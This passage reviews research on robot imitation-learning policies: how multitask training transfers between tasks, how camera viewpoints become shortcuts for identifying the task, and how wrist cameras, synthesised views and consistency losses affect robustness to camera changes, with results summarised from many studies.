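The network also needs to know which task to do. One solution is to give each task its own output layer on top of shared layers, as Toyer and colleagues did in MAGICAL. The other is to give the network an instruction ℓ as an extra input, so the policy becomes π(a | o, ℓ). Vision-language-action models take the second approach, which requires no new layer for a new task and lets people give the robot instructions that never occurred in training.

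Engineers hope that each task will need fewer demonstrations under multitask training, because tasks may share skills such as grasping. They also hope to benefit from the combined recordings, which show more rooms, objects and lighting conditions than those of any single task. Researchers call it positive transfer when training on other tasks improves performance on a given task, and negative transfer when it makes performance worse.

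One cause of negative transfer is that tasks compete for the same parameters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses, which point in the directions that increase each loss fastest. With equal weights, a small training step of size η changes the first task's loss by about

−η (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The first term always reduces the loss, but the second increases it when the gradients point in conflicting directions. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), the bracket equals 1 − 2 = −1, so the first task's loss rises by η while the second task's falls by 3η.

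*Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) shows a mild form of this interference in a toy problem with two tasks, where the correct outputs for each task follow a bell curve. A network trained on both tasks together produced outputs that were too spread out, because pooling the data made the learning signal noisier.

The other main risk is that the network identifies the task by an irrelevant cue, such as the camera angle, and then does the wrong thing when that cue changes. Toyer and colleagues suspected something similar in MAGICAL, where multitask cloning did worse with new colours.

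### Recordings of other tasks can make a policy more robust

Xie and colleagues found that multitask training clearly helped the robot that picked up objects from a cabinet top. Its 115,000 demonstrations also covered other skills and settings, such as opening a fridge and operating a cereal dispenser. Only 35.2% of them, or about 40,000, came from the same setting as the tests. A policy trained on those alone did about as well in familiar conditions as one trained on the full set, but worse under every kind of shift.

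The full dataset was almost three times as large, so quantity could explain the difference. To check, the researchers trained a third policy on a random sample of the full dataset, with as many demonstrations as the second policy had. Only about 14,000 of these came from the test setting, so recordings of fridges and drawers had replaced nearly two thirds of the relevant demonstrations. The third policy still did about as well as the second under most shifts. The exception was new distractor objects, where the third policy succeeded in 44.4% of attempts and the second in 75.0%. The improvement therefore came from adding the other recordings to the relevant ones, since replacing relevant demonstrations with them didn't help.

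*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), makes a more careful comparison. The team trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks of its own, along with public data from other robots. It then compared three kinds of policy: single-task policies trained from scratch, the multitask network without further training, and copies of that network fine-tuned (trained further) on one task. Each policy generally had 200 attempts at each simulated task. The table shows the number of simulated tasks, out of 16, on which a policy's results differed significantly from those of the single-task policy.

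| Policy | Conditions | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | Familiar | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Multitask | Shifted | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Multitask, then fine-tuned | Familiar | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Multitask, then fine-tuned | Shifted | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The multitask network had no consistent advantage over single-task policies until it was fine-tuned, and then mainly under distribution shift. Without fine-tuning, it did worse overall than single-task policies on the real robot, both in familiar conditions and on unfamiliar robot stations. There was no clear difference with new objects and distractors.

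The Toyota team suspects that the multitask network responded unreliably to instructions, partly because its language component was small. It sometimes did a task nobody had asked for. This happened more often after the team removed the motionless frames at the start of some demonstrations, a change that had helped the single-task policies. Some of the public recordings had no instruction, so the team labelled them "do something useful". A programming error also scaled some of the training data wrongly. In a smaller test, a corrected network did slightly better under shift, so the table may understate what multitask training can do.

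Fine-tuning also reduced the number of demonstrations that a new task needed. On five long simulated kitchen tasks, fine-tuned policies matched single-task policies while using less than 30% of the data. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Performance on the simulated tasks improved steadily as the team added more tasks to the initial training.

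The simulated shifts were mostly changes in appearance, such as new lighting, textures and camera positions, so they provide little evidence about how the policies handle objects in places that the demonstrations never covered. The team also trained each policy only once, so its significance tests don't account for differences between training runs.

Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, looked at what further variety adds to a policy that already learns hundreds of tasks. They trained 89 policies, starting from 523 hours of demonstrations of 403 tasks on the target robot. Adding 1,150 hours from 12 other robot set-ups improved success under distribution shift, on new tasks and in following instructions. Adding questions and answers about images helped in the same ways. These examples contain no robot actions, so the training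 loss has two parts:

L = L_action + w L_text

Each example contributes only to the parts for which it has data. Training on robot data alone weakened the network's existing understanding of images and language, a form of negative transfer. Including the other data largely prevented this.

### Two tasks may be too few

Success on several training tasks doesn't guarantee any benefit on others. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) studies networks that edit the actions of an existing robot policy to raise its success rate. The table shows success rates in per cent for three kinds of editor, each trained on the same two tasks.

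| Editor | Two training tasks | 18 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | About 23 |
| Replaces the whole action | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| Adds a correction | 92.0 | 19.7 |
| Makes a correction within fixed limits | 93.5 | 1.0 |

Every editor did very well on its own two tasks and made the policy worse on the others. The editor that replaced the whole action turned failure into success in 4.1% of attempts on the other tasks, but turned success into failure in 21.6%. Training on 16 tasks, and then on 112, raised the first figure and lowered the second for all three kinds of editor. An editor is not a complete policy, but the experiment shows that success on a narrow set of tasks can be misleading.

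### When the scene gives away the task

An instruction matters only if the robot could reasonably do more than one thing in the scene. If every recording with a cabinet shows a robot opening it, a network can learn to open cabinets without using the words "open the cabinet".

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by training policies without instructions. It used LIBERO, which has several sets of simulated tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent.

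| Task set | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can do well without knowing the instruction. In the Goal set, the task in the same scene could be to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The set has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a policy would get by guessing the task. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the success rate was 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

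Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

In this formula, v is the camera image. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known, measured in bits. The left-hand side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. If each scene has only one task, both sides are zero, and the network can fit the training data equally well without using the instruction. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the right-hand side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

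These experiments show that instructions are often unnecessary, but not that ordinary policies ignore them. The policy with instructions clearly used them in the Goal set. But when the instruction and the scene always agree, high scores can't show whether the instruction or the scene determines the robot's actions.

The structure of the data makes the problem worse. *APT* (2026) points out that a recording with hundreds of images usually has only one instruction, so the images the network trains on vary far more than the instructions.

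### How combining datasets creates shortcuts

Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They told each policy to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but each one consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories' datasets.

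Xing and colleagues blame the way such collections are put together, since each laboratory records its own few tasks with its own cameras and backgrounds. In the version they analysed, most of the 27 sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of about 182,000 task descriptions appear in more than one. The background can therefore reveal which laboratory made a recording, and so which tasks are likely.

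Their mathematical account uses normalised mutual information to measure the connection between the relevant factors u, here the instruction and the object's position, and the irrelevant factors v, here the camera's viewpoint:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The entropy H measures the uncertainty about a factor and equals log₂ k bits for a factor with k equally likely values. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. Ī is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

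Suppose that two sub-datasets of equal size have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are unrelated within each one. The result then follows in three steps:

1. Identifying a value of u takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty within a sub-dataset. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and the same holds for v.
2. Knowing v reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more about u, so I(u, v) = 1 bit.
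3. Let C be the total entropy within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then Ī(u, v) = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one object position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. The viewpoint then fully determines the position, so a policy can fit the data without locating the object. If each sub-dataset instead has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and Ī falls to 4/12, or 1/3.

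But the mutual information is one bit in both cases, so the viewpoint identifies the sub-dataset just as reliably when there is more variety. It is less useful, however, because the policy still has to choose between four positions. A policy that learns to locate the object to make that choice may no longer need the viewpoint, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Sharing some values between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information itself. Suppose that each sub-dataset has one camera of its own and that all the objects in a sub-dataset appear equally often:

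| Objects in each sub-dataset | Mutual information | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| One of its own | 1 bit | 1 |
| Two of its own | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| One of its own and one shared | 0.5 bits | 0.40 |

Xing and colleagues give an upper limit for such cases:

Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

S measures the overlap. It is the sum of how often the shared values occur in each sub-dataset, for u and v together, and ranges from 0 to 4. In the last row of the table, C is 2 and S is 1, so the limit is 0.6, above the actual 0.40.

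The proof holds only if shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two objects and the same two cameras, but object A and camera A each appear 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second. S is then 4, so the formula gives Ī = 0. But object A and camera A still tend to occur together, and the actual Ī is about 0.32. Overlap helps, but a few recordings of each combination won't remove the correlation.

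Xing and colleagues also explain why a network might learn from the viewpoint before the instruction. In a simple linear model whose weights all start at zero, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's covariance with the correct action. Moving two groups of viewpoints three times as far apart roughly triples the viewpoint's covariance, and so roughly triples the first change to its weight. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ a lot between laboratories while instructions are fairly similar, so the model would learn the visual cue first. This explanation is plausible but unproven for large networks, which are not linear.

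### Testing the explanation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO's Spatial set, where the robot always puts a bowl on a red plate and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and tested the policies with the pairings swapped. The tests used positions and viewpoints similar to those in the training data, but in new combinations.

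They tested Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset and moving the two ranges closer together each reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies. Success with swapped pairings rose from zero in each case. The policies generally stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task correctly.

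Adding more bowl positions helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, probably because Diffusion Policy had no instructions to learn from. The experiments don't completely separate the effect of variety from the effect of distance, because widening two ranges around fixed centres also narrows the gap between them. Xing and colleagues chose settings near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the size of the improvements doesn't show what to expect in other settings.

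In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a different one for each of ten tasks, reduced MiniVLA's success with swapped pairings to zero. The dataset looked more varied, but each viewpoint now identified its task perfectly. The formula for Ī reflects this, giving about 0.46 when five tasks share each of two viewpoints and 1 when each task has its own.

Xing and colleagues also tried two ways to remove the shortcut that π0 learned during fine-tuning on two pairings of viewpoint and instruction. The experiment used a real robot arm. The left camera recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded 20 with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table every time. The first remedy added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The second used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from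 the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthesised views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

People watched videos of the attempts and gave each one a shortcut score of 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none.

The result for the third object is the best evidence here that another task can improve robustness. The training data didn't show the tissue bag from the right camera or the snack bag from the left, yet the robot handled both much better. Once each camera showed two tasks, the viewpoint no longer determined what to do, and the policy had to use the instruction. With ten attempts per swapped pairing, the robot succeeded in about 4, 15 and 11 of 20 attempts, so the benefit over the original data is fairly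 clear but the difference between the remedies is not. The third object also added demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues didn't test whether adding the same number from a single camera would have helped.

Swapping objects in the images also reduced reliance on the shortcut. In another real-robot experiment, π0 learned to pick up a banana on a yellow tablecloth from one camera, and a watermelon on a bare table from the other. The researchers cut the target fruit out of each image, pasted the other fruit in its place and added the original fruit elsewhere as a distractor. The robot's recorded movement still led to the target. Across swapped pairings, the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. A similar method reduced reliance on the shortcut in simulation, where the original policy had taken it every time. These tests measured whether the robot went for the right object, not whether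 it completed the task.

π0 had already trained on a large multitask dataset before any of these experiments, and a few dozen badly paired demonstrations were still enough to teach it a shortcut. The Toyota team's results favour fine-tuning after multitask training, but the data for fine-tuning need the same care.

### The same data can affect networks differently

The shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the viewpoint experiment with more models and found large differences between models trained on identical demonstrations. π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut in 99% and 100% of attempts with swapped pairings. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it but succeeded in only 10% of those attempts, so avoiding the shortcut did not make it robust.

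When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with others, most of the resulting models took the shortcut more often. A network's scores on general vision-language tests did not predict its behaviour. In the early layers of the models they examined, visual information pushed the planned action towards the shortcut. The models differed in how far the instruction later corrected this.

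Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, a training method that adds a small classifier to identify the task from the visual features alone. The classifier learns to do this better, while the visual part of the policy learns to make it harder. This keeps the visual features changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. The table shows success rates in per cent in the viewpoint experiment.

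| Model | Swapped pairings, before | Swapped pairings, after | Familiar pairings, before | Familiar pairings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 62 | 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

The method failed in one of π0.5's three training runs, where the model still took the shortcut in about 90% of attempts. The method worked better on a real robot that had to place a cup to the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a background towel always matched the side. One variant of SmolVLA failed every time when the researchers reversed these cues, but succeeded in all 40 attempts after scrubbing.

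These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the scrubbing partly based on success with swapped pairings. An engineer who doesn't know which cue will change can't do that. Every experiment also used just two tasks. With hundreds of tasks, the objects on the table would also help identify the task, and making them harder to recognise could hurt performance.

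### When task variety helps

Adding tasks helps most when they share scenes, cameras and objects with the task of interest. Suppose a laboratory wants 160 demonstrations of four tasks and has four camera positions. It could arrange them in these ways:

| Arrangement | Task and camera pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Uncertainty about the task once the camera is known | Ī |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own camera | 4 | 40 | 0 bits | 1 |
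| Each task uses two cameras, and each camera films two tasks | 8 | 20 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Every task uses every camera | 16 | 10 | 2 bits | 0 |

Every row has the same number of tasks, cameras and demonstrations. The first arrangement trains a policy to rely on the camera angle. The last is the safest but takes the most work to set up. The result with the third object suggests that even partial overlap can help a great deal. Where nobody can record the missing pairs, synthesised views or swapped objects can supply some of them.

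There is much less evidence for behaviour shifts, because Xie and colleagues and the Toyota team mostly tested changes of appearance. Xing and colleagues' tests required different movements, but only to places that the training data already covered. If no demonstration of any task covers the left side of the table, adding more tasks of the same kind won't show the robot how to reach there.

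## Alternative camera views

A different camera view can sometimes make up for object positions missing from the recorded demonstrations, because a cup on the left of the table can look the same through a camera on the robot's hand as a cup on the right.

Changing the camera view can mean two different remedies. One is to place the camera, usually on the robot, so that it doesn't capture irrelevant variation. This mainly helps when objects move. The other is to leave the camera in the room and try to make the policy less sensitive to the camera's position, which mainly helps when the camera moves.

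### What a camera on the robot leaves out

Suppose a robot on a flat floor stands at position r and has turned anticlockwise by an angle φ from facing the top of the map. A target stands at g. Measured from a camera fixed to the robot, the target's position is

q = R(−φ)(g − r)

Here R(−φ) undoes the robot's turn. The first coordinate of q is how far the target lies to the robot's right, and the second is how far it lies ahead.

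| Robot | Facing | Target | Target measured from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | Up | (50, 50) | 30 right, 40 ahead |
| (60, 30) | Up | (90, 70) | 30 right, 40 ahead |
| (60, 30) | Left | (20, 60) | 30 right, 40 ahead |

A camera on the ceiling records a different picture in each of the three cases, so a policy trained only on the first won't necessarily treat the others the same way. The robot's own camera records the same picture in all three, apart from the background, so a policy that handles the first case also handles the other two.

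Moving only the target changes the robot's camera image, but a good strategy can compensate for much of that change. Suppose the robot turns until the target is centered and then drives forward. In one such run, the target moves from 37 degrees right to the middle of the image, then grows as the distance falls from 50 to 0. Wherever a new target stands, turning brings it to the middle, and the demonstrations cover what to do from there. The egocentric policies in MAGICAL used this strategy to reach a region in positions that did not appear in any demonstration.

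The argument holds only if the actions are also measured relative to the robot, as "turn right" and "drive forward" are. An arm whose commands are relative to its base is a harder case, because the gripper's camera may record the same picture after the gripper turns 90 degrees, even though the correct command has changed.

The drawback is that much of the scene is out of view. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a target 30 units to the right and 40 ahead, but not one 30 to the right and 20 ahead. The image is the same whether a hidden target is on the left or the right, although the robot should turn in opposite directions. Without memory, a policy can only guess which way to turn or search for the target.

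### Early evidence for egocentric views

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, separated the benefit from the drawback. They trained agents by trial and error, not imitation, to follow instructions in a simple grid world. The agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed.

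With a fixed view of the whole 9 × 9 grid, the agents succeeded in 40% of test trials. With a 5 × 5 window centred on the agent, they succeeded in 60%, close to the 63% that agents reached in a three-dimensional room seen in first person. The gain came from the agent's constant place in the picture, since agents with a centred window large enough to show the whole grid succeeded in 64% of trials. Having to remember hidden parts of the grid therefore does not explain the gain. Each figure averages only five agents, and the test involved new pairings of verb and object, so it provides little evidence about objects in new places.

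Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) made the comparison on robot arms in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*. They trained two policies by behavioural cloning on the same 360 demonstrations of picking a sponge out of a bin. One policy received images from a camera on the wrist and the other from a camera fixed in the room. The table shows success rates in per cent, with 20 attempts per condition.

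| Change | Wrist camera | Room camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Table 5 cm lower | 50 | 10 |
| Table 2.5 cm lower | 80 | 60 |
| Table 2.5 cm higher | 85 | 35 |
| Table 5 cm higher | 65 | 0 |
| New distractors (average of three sets) | 52 | 23 |
| New table textures (average of three) | 28 | 8 |

The policies performed equally well in the original scene, so differences in baseline performance don't confound the comparison. Geometry explains the results for table height. In the image from a single room camera, a sponge on a raised table can look like one further back on the original table, so a policy that relies on that image reaches too far. In the wrist camera's image, the sponge appears close up sooner. Both policies also received the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, so even the wrist policy could memorise the height at which to close its fingers. That may be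 why it did worse when the table moved by 5 cm.

New textures hurt both policies badly. A patterned tabletop fills a wrist camera's picture too, and no choice of viewpoint removes it.

In simulated cube grasping with the same three kinds of change, policies trained with DAgger averaged 92.2% with the wrist view and 64.4% with the room view. The gripper never rotated in these experiments, so they didn't test the awkward case of a turned gripper.

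### When the hand sees too little

Hsu and colleagues then chose six simulated tasks that vary in how much of the relevant scene the wrist camera shows. They trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and tested them with objects in positions excluded from training. In one task, the button could start anywhere in a strip three times as wide as the training strip, except within the training strip itself.

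| Input | Average success in new positions |
|---|---|
| Wrist camera | 69.6% |
| Room camera | 55.6% |
| Both | 67.4% |
| Both, with a bottleneck on the room camera | 84.4% |

The wrist view did better than the room view in the four tasks where it showed enough of the scene. These tasks involve behaviour shifts because the arm has to reach somewhere new, but its motion relative to the button is mostly familiar.

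The wrist-only agent did worse in the other two tasks. In one of them, the goal is to the left or right of the gripper with equal probability, outside the wrist camera's view, and the gripper can't move up or down. In a similar task with a peg, the gripper can rise, and the wrist-only agent eventually had some success by raising it to get a wider view.

Adding the room camera solves the visibility problem but brings back cues that hold only in training. In two of the tasks where the wrist view was enough, the second camera clearly reduced success in new positions. The bottleneck is a compromise. It turns the room image o into a noisy code z and adds a penalty to the training loss:

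β D_KL( p(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) )

D_KL measures how far the code's distribution departs from pure noise, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Any information the network takes from the room camera adds to the penalty, so training pushes it to take only what the wrist camera can't provide. Hsu and colleagues chose β using a sample of the test conditions, so the 84.4% is probably a little too high.

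### Is a wrist camera robust, or just undisturbed?

Many current robot policies receive both views. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues directly tested what the wrist camera contributes by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Change | With wrist camera | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Room camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| New lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 |
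| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 |

The large camera changes move the camera up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or rotate it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. Under these changes, the wrist camera more than triples the success rate.

LIBERO-Plus moves only the room camera. The wrist camera keeps its usual place on the gripper, so the policy may succeed by relying on the wrist view. Another test by Fei and colleagues supports that explanation. They replaced the room camera's image with a black frame, and three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. The wrist view alone is evidently enough for a large share of these tasks. These figures may understate how well a policy could do with that view, because black frames are unfamiliar input.

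A second camera doesn't guarantee this benefit. π0 also takes several images and scored only 15.8% with the room camera moved.

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more telling reverse experiment, which moved one camera at a time and left the other in place. The policy was π0.5, tested on LIBERO's Long set, where it succeeds 92.4% of the time when neither camera is moved.

| Camera moved | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
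|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 85.6 | 46.8 | 14.6 |
| Wrist | 40.8 | 39.8 | 5.2 |

The shifts are defined differently for the two cameras, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, moving the wrist camera by 3 cm could halve the success rate in these tests, so the policy doesn't tolerate new viewpoints in general. The wrist camera lets a policy work without a reliable room camera, which helps if the room camera is the one people knock, but it makes the policy depend on how the wrist camera is mounted.

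*WARP-VLA* (2026) also found large drops in performance after the wrist camera moved, even in models with built-in knowledge of geometry. It adds a trained adapter that corrects the wrist image's features inside the network without measuring the camera's new position.

### Training on many viewpoints

The other remedy tries to make the camera's position irrelevant. Write h(s, c) for the image that a camera in position c records of a scene in state s. The aim is

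π(a | h(s, c)) = π(a | h(s, c′)) for all camera positions c and c′

When commands are measured from the robot's base, the correct command doesn't depend on the camera's position, so engineers can vary that position in the training data as they vary lighting.

Training on varied camera views works well in a simulator. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes, including some with moved cameras, and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs. With the room camera moved, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so this result applies to training data that densely covers the test views.

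Policies succeed much less often from new camera views when their training views are farther apart. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* trained π0 on simulated views spaced evenly around the robot and tested it on the views in between. π0 succeeded in 33.2% of attempts when the training views were 15 degrees apart, 25.5% at 30 degrees and 16.8% at 45 degrees.

Training on varied viewpoints can also lower success at or near the original viewpoint. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 room-camera positions and tested it on four LIBERO task sets. Success rose from 45.0% to 86.2% under large camera shifts but fell from 92.4% to 87.6% under small ones. On the Long set, success from the original viewpoint kept falling as fine-tuning continued. Tolerance of camera movement also did not carry over between tasks. When the new viewpoints came from only one of the ten tasks, success from new viewpoints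 fell on the other nine.

### Synthesising views from one image

Most robot recordings come from one or two fixed cameras, and nobody can go back and film them again. Tian, Wulfe and colleagues (2024), in *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis*, generate the missing views. Their method, VISTA, works in three steps:

1. For each frame of a demonstration, draw a random new camera position.
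2. Have an image generator draw the same scene from there, and try again if the result looks too unlike the original.
3. Train the policy on the new image with the original action.

The generator, ZeroNVS, learned from a wide range of three-dimensional scenes and had probably never processed a picture of a robot arm. The first test changed the view slightly, as if the camera had been knocked or had drifted. The table shows success rates in per cent.

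| Training images | Lift a cube | Thread a needle | Fit a nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view only | 72.7 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Views from ZeroNVS | 95.3 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| Perfect views from the simulator | 100.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |

Generated views recovered most of the lost performance on the easy task but less than half of it on threading. Small distortions probably matter more when the target is a hole. Augmenting with views from PixelNeRF, a weaker generator, gave worse results on every task than no augmentation.

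In a harder test, the camera could be anywhere within 90 degrees around the robot. Across six tasks, success averaged 22% with the original view, 27% with ZeroNVS, and 41% after Tian and colleagues fine-tuned ZeroNVS on pictures from eight other simulated robot tasks. With perfect views, it averaged 79%. The quality of the generated pictures therefore seriously limits success, but so does the range of camera positions, since about a fifth of attempts failed even with perfect views.

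All these tests drew camera positions from the same range as the training views, so they don't show what happens beyond it. Tian and colleagues also found that a wrist camera added to the benefit of synthesised views but was not enough by itself.

### Correcting the picture before the policy receives it

AnyCamVLA moves the image synthesis from training to use. The policy stays as it was, and a separate network redraws each incoming picture as the training camera would have recorded it:

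a = π( F(I, C_test, C_train), ℓ )

F is the redrawing network, I stands for the current images, ℓ is the instruction, and the two C's are the camera positions and lens settings. Redrawing two images takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second.

The table shows success rates in per cent with the room camera moved, averaged over four LIBERO task sets. The camera changes in the study were at most 15 cm and 60 degrees.

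| Policy | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on many views | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| π0.5 with redrawn images | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2 | 54.9 | 46.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with redrawn images | 95.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 |

The original policy wasn't trained on any of the shifted views, yet redrawing beats fine-tuning at each level. Redrawing also works for the wrist camera, where it raised π0.5's average on the Long set from 28.6% to 88.6%. *WARP-VLA* reports even better results for its own adapter under wrist-camera shifts.

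The method depends heavily on the redrawing network. Heo and colleagues had to fine-tune it on 491 simulated scenes that contained none of the benchmark's objects. Without this step, average success on the Long set was 33.2%, compared with 49.0% when the images were left unchanged. Warping the picture as if everything lay flat on the table gave 31.7%. The network needed no fine-tuning for real images. On a real arm, success on four tasks with the redrawn images stayed close to its level from the original viewpoint.

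In practice, the method mainly requires knowing where the camera is. Heo and colleagues even ran the robot with a hand-held phone as the camera, but they tracked the phone with printed markers on the table. The method can fail when there is only one camera and the training view is far from that camera's view, or when something blocks the part of the scene it needs to draw.

### When nobody knows where the camera is

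CamVLA, the model in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, estimates the camera's direction from the picture itself. One part of the network predicts the robot's movement from the camera's viewpoint, such as "10 cm to the right in the picture". Another part predicts the camera's direction relative to the robot's base. A fixed formula combines the two predictions.

If p_c is a point measured from the camera, the same point measured from the base is p_b = R p_c + τ, where R is the camera's rotation and τ its position. A movement is the difference between two points, so τ cancels:

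Δp_b = (R p_c′ + τ) − (R p_c + τ) = R Δp_c

On a flat table, a movement of 10 cm to the right in the camera image can be written as (10, 0). The robot's command is also (10, 0) if the camera's axes line up with the robot's, but it becomes (0, 10) if the camera is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The conversion depends on the camera's orientation and not its position, so only an error in the estimated orientation changes the command. An error of 9 degrees sends the gripper about 1.6 cm off target over a 10 cm move, although later images give the policy a chance to correct itself.

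In simulation, with training views every 15 degrees, CamVLA raised π0's success on the views in between from 33.2% to 51.4%. The gain was nearly the same at the better of the two neighbouring training views, where π0 averaged 36.5% and CamVLA 54.4%, so much of the improvement isn't better generalisation to new views. Measuring movements from the camera seems to make it easier to learn from many training cameras.

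The real-robot results look similar. The researchers trained on five camera positions, then rotated three of the cameras around the robot's base. Each success rate is a percentage of 300 attempts.

| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 |

CamVLA is 13 to 16 points ahead at every angle, including zero. It improves the policy but does not stop the decline as the angle grows. At 15 degrees, its estimate of the camera's position was off by 27 cm and its estimate of the direction by 9.4 degrees, but only the error in direction matters.

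Better estimates of the camera's position and direction would solve only part of the problem, most of which comes from unfamiliar images. With simulated training views every 45 degrees, CamVLA scored 21.2% using its own estimates and 26.3% when given the true values.

### Requiring the same action from two views

Training on many camera views teaches a policy to predict the right action from each image separately. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when the policy predicts different actions from two images of the same moment.

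Their policy, π0.5, produces an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it in steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the adjustment. Let u be the correct velocity and let v₀ and v₁ be the network's outputs for the two views. The loss is

L = ½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

Writing m for the average of the two outputs and d for half their difference turns this into

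L = ‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖²

If the correct value is 1, outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 give the same ordinary loss, 0.01, as outputs of 0.9 and 0.9. The extra term raises the loss for the first pair, so training puts more weight on errors that depend on the camera. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which would make disagreement count 1.4 times as much as it does without the term. Because their code averages the two parts of the loss differently, the actual figure is about 2.8.

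The wrist camera was hidden in training and testing, so the policy couldn't rely on an undisturbed view. The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO and on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus.

| Training | Original camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Paired views, ordinary loss | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired views, agreement term added | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Agreement term on mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

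Most of the improvement comes from seeing many views, and the agreement term adds 7.4 points. The last row is a control in which the term compared pictures of different moments. Different moments require different actions, so forcing agreement pulls the policy towards one average action. The resulting collapse shows that the term doesn't help merely by smoothing the policy's output.

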